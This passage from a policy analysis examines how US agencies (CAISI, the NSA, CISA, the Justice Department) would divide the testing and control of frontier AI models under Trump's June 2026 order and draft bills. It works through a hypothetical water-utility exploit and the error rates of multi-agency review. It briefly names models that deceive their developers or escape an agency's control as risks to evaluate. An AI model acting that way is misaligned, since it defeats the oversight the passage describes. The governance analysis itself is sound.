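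But the taskforce grew out of a memorandum by President Biden, not a statute. NIST's description of it includes no duty to supply experts by a deadline and no procedure for settling disagreements. Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC was a founding member, so the group was better equipped to find dangers than to respond to them.

### The dispute over the NSA

In May 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large AI evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should test models as good at hacking as Mythos, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials resisted, and the administration was "sharply split", Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more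 sway*. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought Commerce should also have a role, Defense One (2026) reported.

Trump's June order gave the NSA's director the decision on which models count as "covered frontier models", though it did not create the new center. The officials the director must consult include the head of CISA but nobody from Commerce. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. Transformer later heard that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, so CAISI may have more influence in practice than the order gives it.

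The NSA is well placed to help test models' hacking ability. It breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones, so it can compare a model with the best human hackers. It also has the secure computers and cleared staff that secret tests require. Hacking tests often have to be secret because publishing them could reveal unpatched flaws or let developers train their models on the answers.

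The main objection is that nobody outside the government can check the NSA's work. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. As of September 10, the White House had still not published even the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

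The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already trying out Mythos to test American military defenses and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. An agency that relies on a model has a reason to oppose restrictions on it, or to favor restrictions that keep it from everyone else.

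A June 5 presidential memorandum adds to this conflict. It told security agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, but also to get the most advanced models to their own staff without delay, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Officials under pressure to adopt a model quickly are not the best people to decide whether it needs more testing.

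The NSA is well suited to testing a model's hacking skills, but it has no special expertise in judging whether a model deceives its developer or helps someone make a biological virus. The White House has also told developers that the voluntary program won't cover open-weight models, which CAISI already tests.

The Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. The research centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But their funding comes from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers. CAISI could repeat a sample of the NSA's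 tests instead, if some of its staff had the necessary clearances.

### What the proposals would require

Congress's June 16 draft of the AI Security and Innovation Act would require CAISI's director to consult the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The commerce secretary would report to Congress on these consultations every year.

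The bill would require CAISI to consult other agencies without requiring them to consult it. The NSA would not have to ask for CAISI's opinion before classifying a model, and the Energy Department would not have to lend CAISI any scientists. The bill would also give CAISI's director a seat at White House meetings on AI, but other agencies could still make decisions over the director's objection.

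OpenAI would have other agencies do more of the work. Under its blueprint, the government would direct national security and scientific agencies to support CAISI's evaluations and "immediately make available" staff and data on cyberattacks and weapons. The White House would coordinate this help. CAISI could do classified computing on its own machines, another agency's or a commercial provider's.

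Requiring other agencies to help CAISI is probably the most useful idea in any of the proposals for sharing work, because CAISI can't afford to build all the capabilities it needs itself. But if the duty to help is vague, the NSA could satisfy it by sending one junior analyst. Congress could require each agency to name a team of a minimum size, and let CAISI report to Congress any agency that refuses a request.

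The draft Great American AI Act focuses on cooperation on cybersecurity. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would work with CISA on the security of open-source software, and CISA would pay maintainers of critical packages to fix flaws. AI companies would have to give those maintainers access to models that can find and repair vulnerabilities. NIST and the Energy Department would set up centers for testing AI security. The draft would also renew a law that lets companies and the government share information about threats without risking lawsuits.

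The FRONTIER Act creates far fewer links with other agencies. The July House text gives no task to the NSA, CISA or the Energy Department. Developers would send incident reports to the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". That is a reasonable way to prevent leaks, but the bill doesn't specify whether people at other agencies could qualify.

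If foreign spies stole a model's weights, the developer might have to tell only the Under Secretary, because it must tell law enforcement only if there is an imminent risk to people, which might be hard to show on the first day. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would have the best chance of tracing the thieves, but the bill doesn't require anyone to notify them. Congress could add a requirement to send them reports of theft within hours.

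The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's "lawful activity." The Under Secretary would therefore have little say over how the NSA used a model to attack foreign networks, even if the model might escape the agency's control.

### From a test result to a response

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model in March 2027, before Congress has passed a new law. In a joint test, the model uses a previously unknown flaw to break into a copy of a control system that many water utilities use.

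1. Confirming the result. Evaluators from CAISI and the NSA repeat the attack. CAISI tells the developer and recommends safeguards, which the developer may refuse.
2. Classifying the model. The NSA's director decides that it is a covered frontier model, and the developer may agree to the voluntary review of up to 30 days.
3. Fixing the software. Trump's June order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to confirm flaws and coordinate patches. Once a patch exists, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install it, but it can only advise a city's water utility.
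4. Restricting the model. If the developer plans to release it unchanged, BIS could try another export-control letter. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would need to issue an emergency order instead.
5. Responding to an attack. If criminals later use the model against utilities, CISA helps the victims and the Justice Department prosecutes the criminals. It could sue the developer only if the developer had also broken a law.

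Authority overlaps most in the first three steps. CAISI, the NSA and the Treasury's clearinghouse could all study the same flaw and contact the same software company. That wastes time, but it is less dangerous than each agency assuming that another has contacted the company.

The NSA also has mixed motives in the third step, because it might want to use the flaw against a foreign country. The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for spying, and the NSA provides its secretariat. Developers might stop volunteering models if testing them gave the NSA new ways to break into networks. A law should require the government to report flaws found in these tests to the software's maker, unless an official outside the intelligence agencies gives written approval for a short delay.

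No agency has a clear duty to warn the water utilities before an attack. Once CISA's reporting rules take effect, a 2022 law will require federal agencies to forward reports of cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours, but a successful test on a copy is not an incident. The FRONTIER Act would not fill this gap, because a dangerous test result is not one of its four kinds of critical safety incident. A licensed auditor would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary only if the risk was catastrophic and imminent.

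The AI Security and Innovation Act could make it harder to warn likely victims, because CAISI could not publish information from a company without that company's consent, and a notice to thousands of utilities might count as publication. Congress should make CISA responsible for these warnings, require CAISI to send CISA severe findings within 24 hours, and state that the warnings don't need the developer's permission.

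### Who would go to court?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write the rules and the attorney general would enforce them in court. The attorney general could seek fines and court orders, see unredacted assessments from licensed auditors, and enforce the commerce secretary's emergency orders. Experienced government lawyers would handle the cases, so the new office would not need its own litigation department.

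If the Justice Department declined to sue, the Under Secretary would have no way to bring the case, though state attorneys general who had opted in could still act. Congress could copy the rule for some FTC cases, which lets the commission sue in its own name if the Justice Department hasn't sued within 45 days of the commission's referral.

The Justice Department could gain a second role if developers wanted to slow down together. Competitors that agree to delay a product risk breaking antitrust law. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would let companies coordinate a delay to reduce AI security risks if they first notified the attorney general in writing. Antitrust lawyers could judge whether the companies were dividing up a market, but they would need CAISI's help to determine if the danger was real.

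### One lead agency or several?

The June order puts three departments in charge of the voluntary framework and has them consult three more officials. This gives the government a wide range of expertise, but makes it hard to know whom to blame for a mistake. The same problem arose with the Fable 5 decision, when the head of BIS pointed to CAISI's evaluation.

Sharing the final decision would also cause errors of its own. Imagine that four agencies review each model independently and that each wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe models. If any one of them could stop a release, together they would stop

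1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 percent

of safe models. If all four had to agree before the government could act, and each recognized 80 percent of dangerous models, the government would act on only

0.8⁴ = 41 percent

of the dangerous ones. Real agencies would share evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. But both rules are worse than having one official hear all four opinions and decide.

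That official should not be the head of the NSA. A single security agency would have too much power over the industry if it chose the tests, kept the results secret, used the models and decided who else could have them. The public would also struggle to notice any abuse. CAISI lacks the NSA's expertise and secrecy, which is a reason for the NSA to run some of the tests but not to take charge. Britain's AI Security Institute leads its government's work on frontier AI and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

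In an American version, CAISI could coordinate every test and a civilian regulator could make the final decision. The developer would submit its model once, to a secure site that all the testers used, which would leave fewer copies to steal. The NSA would run the classified hacking tests and the Energy Department the nuclear ones while CAISI ran its own. If these took 14, 14 and 20 days, testing would take 20 days in total, compared with 48 if the agencies took turns.

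Each agency would send the regulator a signed conclusion, and the regulator would have to explain in writing any decision to reject one. If the evidence was classified, developers' employees with security clearances could see it and respond. The other agencies would keep their existing powers. For example, CISA could still order a federal agency to install a patch without waiting for the regulator, and the FBI could still pursue a thief.
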